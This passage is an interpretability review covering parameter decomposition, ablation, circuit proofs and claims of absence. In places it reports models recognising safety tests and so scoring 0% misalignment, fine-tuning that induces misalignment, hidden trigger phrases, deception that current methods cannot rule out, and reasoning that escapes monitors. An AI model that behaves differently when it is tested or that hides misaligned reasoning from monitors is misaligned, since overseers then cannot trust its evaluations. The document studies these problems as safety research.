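An option that takes less compute is to leave the network dense and require sparse connections between the dictionary's latents. Farnik and colleagues (2025), cited by Gao and colleagues, trained sparse autoencoders so that the Jacobian between their latents is sparse. The Jacobian lists how much each later latent changes in response to a small change in each earlier one.

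For a transcoder, the penalty could go directly on the virtual weights $V_{ji}$ between features:

$$\lVert y - \hat y \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i + \mu \sum_{i,j} |V_{ji}|.$$

The first two terms are the usual reconstruction error and activation penalty, and the third penalizes connections. A large enough $\mu$ removes weak and useless connections from the graph.

The interference weights are still in the network. In the earlier example of two features in one dimension, the network returns 0 for both when both are active. A transcoder without the interference weights would return 1 for both, which is correct for the task but doesn't match the network's output, so the difference would go into an error node. The penalty therefore moves interference from the connections into the reconstruction error, where an analyst could mistake it for a missed feature.

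### Splitting the weights into components

Parameter decomposition treats all of a network's weights as one long list, $\theta$, and tries to write it as a sum of components of the same length. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, set three conditions: the components must add up to $\theta$, the network should need as few of them as possible on any one input, and each should be as simple as possible. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), has a loss term for each condition:

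$$\underbrace{\mathrm{MSE}\Big(\theta, \sum_c P_c\Big)}_{\text{sum}} + \underbrace{\beta_1\, D\big(f_\theta(x), f_{\kappa}(x)\big)}_{\text{few}} + \underbrace{\beta_2 \sum_{c\ \text{active}} \sum_{l,m} |\lambda_{c,l,m}|^p}_{\text{simple}}.$$

For each input, the method uses gradients to estimate how much each component $P_c$ affects the output. The second term adds the most influential components into a smaller set of weights $\kappa$ and measures how far the resulting output is from the original. In the third term, the $\lambda$s are the singular values of a component's matrix in layer $l$, and $p$ is less than 1. This term favours components with few nonzero singular values, so that each component reads and writes along few directions and involves few layers.

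The correct decomposition of the ReLU toy model is known. When only feature $c$ is active, the network uses only the column of $W$ that stores it, so each component should contain one column and zeros elsewhere. For five features in two dimensions, APD's components matched the columns with an average cosine similarity of 0.998. Singular value decomposition, the standard way to split a matrix, could have found at most two components.

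However, the matching columns were about 11% too short. The components still added up to $W$, so the missing part of each column must have been in other components. Braun and colleagues suspect this happened because strong interference in the model's output led each component to reproduce a little of the noise from the others. With 40 features in 10 dimensions, the columns were about 6.5% too short and training was more reliable.

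They also tested APD on the network of 50 neurons that applies a ReLU to each of 100 inputs. Researchers dispute whether that network computes in superposition, but the test only requires the components to match its weights. APD found a component for each of the 100 functions. Removing half of the components at random barely changed the output in most cases, as long as the components for the active inputs were kept. Some components also computed part of a second function. When the neurons were split between two layers, APD found components that spanned both layers, but with more errors.

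APD avoids activation dictionaries, but it can still make recovery errors, such as the short columns. Its residual consists of the difference between the summed components and the network's weights, and the change in output when only the active components are used. Each APD component also takes as much memory as the whole network, which rules out large models.

### Random and adversarial ablation

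*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) saves memory by splitting each matrix separately into pieces that read along one direction and write along another:

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^{\top}.$$

It also replaces the gradient estimates with a second network that predicts each piece's importance $g_c$, from 0 to 1, on the given input. Training multiplies each piece by a random number between $g_c$ and 1 and penalises any change in the output. A piece with importance 1 is therefore left intact, while one with importance 0 can be scaled by any number from 0 to 1. The method is more stable than APD, avoids its shrinkage and is better at recovering the known mechanisms in toy models.

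Random masks are needed because a meaningless decomposition could pass an easier test. For example, a decomposition could have a separate component for every training input, used only on that input and built to give the right output there. It would need only one component at a time and its output would always be right, but the components would be a lookup table with no relation to the network's mechanisms. Random masks make this decomposition fail because they partly switch on the other components, which corrupts the output.

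But random masks rarely hit on the most damaging combination. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues at Goodfire, an interpretability research company, added a search for it in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026). Their method, VPD, has five loss terms.

| Loss term | What it penalises |
|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | Change in the output under the most damaging masks the search can find |
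| Stochastic reconstruction | Change in the output under random masks |
| Importance | The number of pieces needed on each input |
| Frequency | Pieces that are needed on many inputs |
| Remainder | The size of $\Delta = W - \sum_c U_c V_c^{\top}$ |

The remainder $\Delta$ counts as a component with importance 0, so the parts always add up exactly to the network's weights.

The frequency term stops unrelated circuits from merging. Suppose eight circuits are each needed on 100 tokens of a batch, never two at once, and could fit into a single piece. The importance term would be 800 whether they were merged or separate. The frequency term multiplies each piece's total importance $n$ by $\log_2(1 + n)$, which gives about 7,700 for the merged piece and a total of 5,300 for eight separate ones.

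### Results on a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Of the 38,912 pieces they allowed, about 10,000 stayed in use, and an average of 205 were needed per token. The table shows how well the model predicts text with different parts of the decomposition in place. The last column gives the share of the original training needed to reach the same prediction quality.

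| Version of the model | Loss | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All the pieces, without $\Delta$ | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Each piece multiplied by its importance | 2.99 | 9% |

The remainder in the weights is therefore harmless. Most of the residual comes from deciding that a piece doesn't matter on a given input.

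Removing only pieces that the method rated unimportant can wreck the model if the masks are chosen adversarially. After 20 steps of searching for damaging masks, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.83. It rose to 3.8 after 80 steps and 40 after 320, compared with 67 for setting every weight matrix to zero.

Some of that damage may be interference. Suppose 1,000 unimportant pieces each change a logit by 0.01, half upwards and half downwards. The net change is zero whether all of them are on or all are off, but a search that keeps only the 500 upward ones shifts the logit by 5. Gross and colleagues ran into the same difficulty in their proofs. Bushnaq and colleagues accept that full robustness is the wrong target and that they do not know how much is enough. They suggest requiring robustness to the removals an analyst is likely to make, and think much more robustness is achievable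 than they have reached.

The choice of test greatly changes the circuit. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Pruning without an adversary left six pieces, which raised the probability to 0.895. They form two pathways: one carries femaleness forward from "princess", and the other detects a verb that often comes before a pronoun. But with damaging masks on the other pieces, the probability fell below 0.0005. Pruning against an adversary left 150 pieces, and the probability under damaging masks was 0.443. The six-piece circuit is easy to understand but leaves out most of what the model does, and nobody has fully interpreted the 150-piece circuit.

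VPD fills the gap that frozen attention leaves in earlier circuit graphs. Because it also splits the query and key matrices, each attention score becomes a sum over pairs of pieces. In one layer, a query piece responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", a key piece responds to "it", and together they make two of the heads attend from the verb back to the pronoun. The pair sometimes also links a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

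VPD also seems to avoid feature splitting. It kept using between 6,500 and 7,000 pieces as the number available varied from half to four times the usual number, while transcoders used nearly all the latents they were given. With each method's standard training, VPD also preserved more of the model's performance than transcoders did for the same number of active parts. That advantage disappeared when both methods were trained on the same objective, although VPD still did better on tests that differed from its training.

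In one experiment, Bushnaq and colleagues rewrote a single piece by hand so that the model completed emoticons with a surprised face. The edit worked, but ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same result with fewer side effects. The researchers had also chosen a task for which the model had unusually specific pieces.

Fully decomposing large models is not yet feasible. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey reduce the computation required by decomposing only what the model needs for chosen inputs, such as web style sheets. One large component covers everything else. The residual then depends mostly on what the analyst decides in advance to leave unexplained.

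### Whether mechanisms add up

Every version of parameter decomposition assumes that a network's weights are the sum of its mechanisms' weights. This can fail when circuits share a weight, as in the example from Olah and colleagues, where one weight doubles two features that point in opposite directions. The decomposition has to return a single component that doubles anything along that line, so it cannot give each circuit its own component.

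A single component may be the right answer for a purely linear layer. A commenter in the discussion *attribution based parameter decomposition* argues that such a layer should come out as one component, however many the method allows, because it is one mechanism. The commenter adds that a network cannot hold more independent mechanisms than its parameters have room for, so requiring the components to sum to the network's parameters should not exclude any real mechanism.

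This shows that there is enough room to store mechanisms as a sum, but not that training stores them that way. For each combination of a network's mechanisms, there might be a set of weights that runs it, but those sets need not be sums of the same fixed components. Training may also settle on a shared weight of 2.5 when one circuit would work best with 2 and another with 3. A decomposition could then describe that weight perfectly without containing either idealised circuit.

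A commenter on *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* raises the related problem that a matrix cannot be split into more pieces than its larger dimension unless a nonlinear step follows it. Without that step, an unneeded piece must add exactly zero, so its reading direction must be orthogonal to every input that doesn't need it. In *m* dimensions, at most *m* pieces can each have an input that needs only that piece. A ReLU relaxes this limit by removing small false signals, but every MLP's output also has a direct linear path to the logits, where no ReLU removes them.

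The Goodfire model is well below this limit. The larger dimension of each of its 24 matrices sums to 36,864, and only about 10,000 pieces were in use. Either this small model has fewer separate mechanisms than its width allows, or the method merged some of them. Some evidence suggests merging. One piece in the "princess" circuit responds both to women's names and to scientific text, and some others seemed to have two unrelated functions. Poor robustness to adversarial masks could also mean that the mechanisms do not add together, but interference and incomplete training would produce it too.

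## What a circuit account with a residual can support

None of these methods removes the residual entirely, and how much that matters depends on what the analyst wants to claim. A bank can claim that its lending model represents an applicant's nationality even if nearly everything else about the model is unexplained. But to claim that nationality never affects a decision, the bank must explain almost all of the model.

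### Levels of claim

Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels. At the lowest, some decoder can detect the feature. At the highest, the account predicts the results of changes that the analyst did not use to build it. A claim can meet a higher level without meeting every lower one. In tests by Korznikov and colleagues, for instance, dictionaries with nearly random directions edited some facts about as well as trained ones, so an intervention can work even if the analyst has not found the network's own directions.

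The table adapts this scale to circuits and adds a stricter claim at the end.

| Claim | What would establish it | Residual it tolerates |
|---|---|---|
| This information is present | A decoder detects it on new inputs better than guessing would | Any amount |
| This intervention works | Changing the feature changes the behaviour and leaves other behaviour intact | A large one, if the tests cover its effects |
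| This circuit is enough for the behaviour | The circuit performs the behaviour while everything else is ablated | A small one in loss or KL, under the chosen ablation |
| This account predicts new cases | Its predictions hold on inputs and interventions that the analyst did not use | One that seldom changes the outcome in those cases |
| Nothing else matters here | A limit on the effect of everything left out | One that cannot change the outcome on any input |

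The last two rows differ in which inputs count. Let $M(x)$ be the margin by which the account favours its answer on input $x$, and let $r(x)$ be what everything left out adds to that margin. The network gives the predicted answer whenever

$$M(x) + r(x) > 0.$$

To predict new cases, the account needs the leftover to be smaller in size than the margin on most of them. Showing that nothing else matters requires this on every input, including untested ones. Suppose the margin is always 2, and the leftover is usually between −0.5 and 0.5 but reaches −3 on one input in a million. The account then predicts almost perfectly, but something outside it changes the result on that rare input.

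### Detecting and steering

A claim that a concept is present in a model can often be supported without a circuit. Shi and colleagues describe a comparison over 500 concepts in which simple directions fitted to labelled examples detected the concepts better than autoencoder latents did. Autoencoder dictionaries are more useful when the analyst doesn't know in advance what to look for.

Interventions can succeed even when the analyst understands little of the model. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on the activations of the language model Pythia-70M to distinguish two professions, using data in which gender predicted profession perfectly. They traced the classifier's output to 67 of the model's latents. A person examined these latents and switched off the 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. The table gives the lowest accuracy for any group in a balanced test set, as Shi and colleagues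 report it.

| Version of the classifier | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 24.4% | 18.2% |
| Same number of random latents off | 24.4% | 18.0% |
| Chosen latents off | 76.0% | 50.0% |
| Chosen latents off, classifier retrained | 89.0% | 92.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 91.9% | 93.1% |

A residual is acceptable for this edit because the researchers measured the edit's result directly. The accuracy figures already include any effect the unexplained parts have on this task. However, the demonstration covers only one task, and the person choosing the latents knew which cue to remove.

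Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a similar success with a single latent. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 two-choice questions correctly. Adding harmful intent to the prompts lowered its accuracy to 48.1%, and steering against one refusal latent raised it back to 93%. The experiment did not include broad tests for side effects, so the result supports a claim about these questions only.

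Steering can also make a safety test more accurate. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a 2025 post from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% for misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests because it often recognised that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. This showed that the 0% was misleading, even though the researchers had no full account of how the model recognises a test. The steering removed only part of the awareness, so the rate without any awareness is still unknown.

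A latent that detects a concept well may not steer the model well. Shi and colleagues report that Cassano and colleagues tested published methods that erase a concept from image generators by pushing the concept's latents to negative values. Between 43% and 61% of the resulting images had visible faults, compared with 1 to 2% for the unmodified generators. The latents did locate the concept. When the researchers used them only to find the affected patches, then replaced those patches, the fault rate of one method fell from 57% to 16.3%.

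### Predicting new cases

A circuit should give an analyst more information than a list of features does, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) tests whether it does. Some transcoder latents respond to similar text but have different effects when researchers steer with them. Researchers gave a language model groups of three to five such latents, and it had to pick the one that would steer a given prompt. A score of 0 means it always ranked the right latent first, and random ranking would score 0.5.

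| Information about each latent | Score |
|---|---|
| Text that activates it most | 0.457 |
| The same, plus the tokens it promotes | 0.446 |
| Activating text, plus its connections to later latents | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The connections help, but the predictions are still much closer to random than to perfect, and there were only ten groups. Gao and colleagues' bracket circuit did better at this level, because it predicted particular mistakes that the whole network then made. That network's sparse weights probably made the circuit easier to get right.

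### How the ablation changes the verdict

To show that a circuit is enough for a behaviour, the analyst has to replace the outputs of the rest of the network with other values, and the choice of values can decide the result. Suppose a network answers a two-way question correctly when the total support for the right answer exceeds 3. The analyst's circuit contributes 1. Component B contributes 2 to whichever answer its input calls for, so it contributes −2 if its value is taken from an input that calls for the other answer. Both answers are equally common, so B's average contribution is 0. Component C contributes 3 on every input. In the intact network, total support is therefore 6, and the network is always right.

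| What replaces B and C | Total support | Accuracy of the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 1 + 0 + 0 = 1 | 0% |
| Their averages | 1 + 0 + 3 = 4 | 100% |
| Their values on a random other input | 1 ± 2 + 3 = 6 or 2 | 50% |
| The worst values they ever take | 1 − 2 + 3 = 2 | 0% |

All four figures are correct. Zero ablation removes both the information about the input and the constant that the rest of the network relies on, so the circuit fails for a reason unrelated to the question. Mean ablation keeps that constant and removes only the information about the input. Substituting values from another input also supplies wrong information half the time. Li and Janson's optimal ablation uses the constant that does the least damage, which is the opposite of the bottom row.

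Real circuits show the same dependence: Drori's pronoun circuits grew about tenfold when the ablation used averages instead of zeros. A faithfulness score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which ablation was used. The ablation should match the claim. Averages suit a claim about where the information comes from, while worst-case values are needed for a claim that the circuit works whatever the rest of the network does.

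### Several circuits for one behaviour

In the same example, component B would also pass as the circuit, although it shares nothing with the analyst's circuit. With averages everywhere else, the support is 2 + 3 = 5, so B also gives the right answer every time. An analyst who removed the components one at a time would find that neither is necessary, because the support stays above 3 in both cases. The network fails only when both are removed, which brings the support down to 3.

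This can happen on a large scale even in a tiny network, such as the XOR network in which Méloux and colleagues found 85 perfect circuits. Features have a milder version of the problem. Shi and colleagues describe a test in which Leask and colleagues trained two dictionaries of 3,072 latents on the same activations from different random starts. In one dictionary, 94% of the latents had a match in the other with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, and about 180 did not. In related experiments by Gerasimov and colleagues, the latents that did not reappear had weak effects, and most of them responded to rare surface details of the text. Because their effects are weak, these latents are less of a concern for claims about behaviour, but a description of one may not apply to the next dictionary.

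A circuit can still be enough for a behaviour if the analyst discovers a second circuit that is also enough. But to support the claim that one of them is *the* mechanism, the analyst needs to find an input or an intervention on which the two circuits give different predictions and the network's behaviour matches one of them.

### Proving that nothing else matters

Gross and colleagues test the strictest claim on their 151 transformers, which output the largest of four numbers with an average accuracy of 0.9992. They think of a proof as a "pessimal ablation", which corresponds to the bottom row of the ablation table.

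The proof that guarantees 0.953 uses only part of the account, namely that the network consists of an attending step, a copying step and a direct path from the last number to the output. It uses this structure to show that the network is right on an input if it is right on a set of simpler ones. Each simpler input keeps the original's largest and last numbers, and fills the other places with copies of the largest number and of at most one other number from the original. There are 16.8 million possible inputs, but only about 87,000 combinations of a largest number, a last number and one other. The analyst checks these combinations, allowing for the number of copies and the worst order.

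To stay short, the shorter proofs avoid checking even that many combinations and instead find the worst case for each part of the network separately. The resulting bound can be far too pessimistic. Suppose one part contributes $y$ to the margin and another contributes $-y$, where $y$ is either 10 or −10. The total is always 0, but the worst value of each part is −10. Adding these gives −20, which would require $y$ to have both values at once. Gross and colleagues reduce this error by moving the average effect of a shared variable from one part into the other before taking the worst cases. In one family of short proofs, this raised the guarantee from 0.349 to 0.702. Further shortcuts lowered it again, to 0.61 in one version and 0.283 in another.

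Errors in a chain of matrices are harder to control. The attention scores come from multiplying four matrices, and the product is almost entirely one pattern, "attend more to larger numbers", which is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest. Replacing the whole product with that pattern causes little error. Simplifying each of the four matrices before multiplying them saves computation, but a proof must then allow for the worst case, in which the parts dropped from the matrices combine to produce the largest possible error.

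A rough calculation shows how much the worst-case bound can exaggerate the error. If each leftover reads and writes along random directions in the 32-dimensional stream, two neighbouring leftovers typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{32}$, or 0.18. The four matrices meet at three places, so the product of the leftovers shrinks by a factor of about $0.18^3$, or 0.006. The bound assumes no shrinkage, so it exaggerates this term about 180 times. In the real networks, Gross and colleagues found that the bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error and gave no useful guarantee.

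They call such errors structureless because they know of no short explanation for why the errors fail to line up. The study does not show that superposition causes the errors. Interference is a plausible source, since 64 numbers share 32 dimensions, but random variation left over from training would affect the proof in the same way.

A more accurate account gives better guarantees. Among proofs of the same kind, the guarantee was tighter for networks whose attention was closer to the single pattern. But even for the proofs with the clearest trend, this closeness explained only 41% of the variation in tightness between networks.

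Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might settle for typical-case estimates, which treat the unexplained terms as unrelated unless there is a known reason to connect them. For $n$ terms of size $\epsilon$ with random signs, the two approaches give

$$\text{worst case: } n\epsilon, \qquad \text{typical case: } \sqrt{n}\,\epsilon.$$

If there are 10,000 error terms of size 0.01, their sum could be as large as 100, but its typical size is about 1. If the account's margin is 5, the worst case could overturn its conclusion, although a sum that large would be five standard deviations from zero under the typical-case estimate. That estimate assumes the terms are unrelated, and correlated features could give many of them the same sign.

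Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, hope to keep guarantees by borrowing from renormalisation, the method physicists use to work out which small-scale details affect large-scale behaviour. An analyst would use it to limit the influence of the fine detail an explanation discards. This is still a research agenda, and they acknowledge that it may produce diagnostics instead of guarantees.

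### Rare and adversarial inputs

An attacker searches for an input $x$ on which the unexplained terms line up so that $r(x) < -M(x)$. Gorton and Lewis, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that superposition is a major reason, and perhaps the main one, why such inputs are easy to find.

They trained 30 of the ReLU toy models, each with 100 features and 20 dimensions. The share of features active on an input ranged from all of them down to a tenth. They measured superposition as features per dimension,

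$$\frac{\sum_i \lVert w_i \rVert^2}{m},$$

which is above 1 when a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. They then used the gradient to look for a damaging change to each input, no larger than a tenth of the average input's length. Networks with more superposition were more vulnerable, except for a dip where the features formed opposite pairs. With a different attack, which Elhage and colleagues had designed for these models, the correlation between superposition and vulnerability was about 0.99.

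Those networks also saw different data, so superposition may not account for the whole trend. Gorton and Lewis therefore ran another experiment in which they kept the data the same and included attacked inputs in the training. The resulting networks were more robust and had fewer features per dimension, and their feature directions overlapped about half as much. They were often more robust than their amount of superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter as well.

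The evidence from real networks is weaker. Gorton and Lewis compared versions of ResNet18, an image classifier, that other researchers had trained to resist attacks of different strengths. Nobody can measure superposition directly in such a network, so they used the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders as a substitute. The more robust versions had lower errors at the same number of active latents. Gorton and Lewis could think of no explanation other than reduced superposition, but training against attacks may instead have suppressed dense variation over perpendicular directions, which raises an autoencoder's error even without superposition.

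They also counted active latents during attacks. In the last stage of the classifier, a strong attack with many steps raised the average from 126 to 351, while a one-step attack raised it only to 128. The count should rise like this if the strong attack works by slightly activating many overlapping features, but it might also rise on any unusual input that the dictionary fits badly.

Later work has not settled the question. Stevinson and colleagues widened their small classifiers until every class could have its own dimension, which removed the need for overlap but also gave the networks more capacity. Shi and colleagues add that studies of adversarial training use different proxies for the number of features and report different trends. The missing experiment would reduce overlap at a fixed width and check whether robustness improves while ordinary performance stays the same.

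Minegishi and colleagues (2026), whose work Shi and colleagues describe, propose that training a model to use one feature more also strengthens features with overlapping directions, including harmful ones. They fine-tuned Gemma-2 2B on a mixture of secure and insecure code, a kind of training that can make a model misbehave on unrelated questions. Dropping the half of the data closest to toxic features cut the number of misaligned answers from 87 to 57. This worked better than dropping random examples and about as well as using a language model to select which examples to drop. If this explanation is right, a circuit account may stop being accurate after a small amount of training on something apparently unrelated.

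### Claims of absence

An analyst can show that a model has a circuit for something by finding one example, but showing that it has none requires ruling out every possible place for it. Elhage and colleagues, who made this argument in 2022, wanted to be able to say that a model will never deliberately deceive anyone. They argued that listing all of the model's features was a promising approach, because an analyst could then make statements about every one of them. The main obstacle is superposition, which prevents analysts from reading that list off the neurons.

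Even a complete list of a model's features would not be enough to rule out deceptive behaviour, because a model that understands people presumably needs a feature for deception, if only to recognise it in a story. Elhage and colleagues therefore suggested a subtler claim, that the features for deception play no part in certain circuits. Showing this would require a full account of those circuits as well as the full list of features.

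Current dictionaries are far from complete. According to Shi and colleagues, Templeton and colleagues expected even their largest dictionary, with 34 million latents, to fall orders of magnitude short of the full set of features in Claude 3 Sonnet. Many features could account for only a small share of the variance. A feature that is active on one token in a million, and is then as large as a typical activation, contributes about a millionth of the total variance, so a residual of 20% could contain 200,000 such features.

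A latent that stays inactive is not good evidence that its feature is absent either, because absorption can keep it inactive on some inputs where the feature is present. Shi and colleagues cite a test on artificial data in which some latents had the right direction but never became active when their feature was present. Testing on more text helps, but a trigger that occurs on average once in ten million tokens still has a 37% chance of never appearing in a sample of that size, and an attacker can choose a secret phrase that doesn't appear in ordinary text at all.

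A proof can rule out behaviour that nobody has looked for, but only if that behaviour would cause more errors than the proof's bound allows. The guaranteed accuracy of 0.953 for the four-number networks allows mistakes on nearly 800,000 of the 16.8 million inputs, so a network could still contain a hidden rule that gives a wrong answer for one particular combination of numbers. To exclude such a rule, the analyst would have to show that the network is right on every input, which for these networks means trying them all.

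The bank can support a narrower claim of absence without a circuit account. It could take 10,000 real applications, change only the stated nationality and see whether any decision changes. If none does, it can be 95% confident that the same change would alter fewer than about 3 in 10,000 decisions on similar applications. But this test does not rule out that the model infers nationality from a name or an address, and the result may not hold for unusual applicants. A circuit account could help by suggesting which other inputs to vary.

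### How much understanding safety work needs

Some of the largest interpretability teams no longer treat a complete account as their main goal. Google DeepMind's team announced in December 2025 that it had moved to a "pragmatic" approach, arguing that researchers can have a significant impact without near-complete understanding. The steering examples above support that view, since in each the researchers could check the result without explaining the rest of the model.

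Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, that the team used to focus on fully understanding models by breaking them into interpretable components. Over the previous year, it gave more weight to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to new research that describes model cognition at other levels of abstraction. The practical work includes finding the causes of unwanted behaviour and monitoring for misalignment that a model doesn't put into words.

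Part of the reason is that models now do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Recent incidents, including attacks by AI systems on real people and computers, have also created a need to investigate what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

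The residual limits these two uses to different degrees. An investigation concerns something that has already happened, so researchers can often replay the situation, change the suspected cause and see whether the behaviour changes. When a monitor raises an alarm, people can follow it up. But the absence of an alarm doesn't show that no misaligned thought is present, because one in the unexplained part of the activations would not set off the alarm.

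Some researchers think a much fuller account is still possible. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) finds that a model's own neurons are sparse, predictable and easy to describe briefly. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata) argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the mixed neurons in early image models. If they are right about large language models, the neurons could provide much of the list that Elhage and colleagues wanted.
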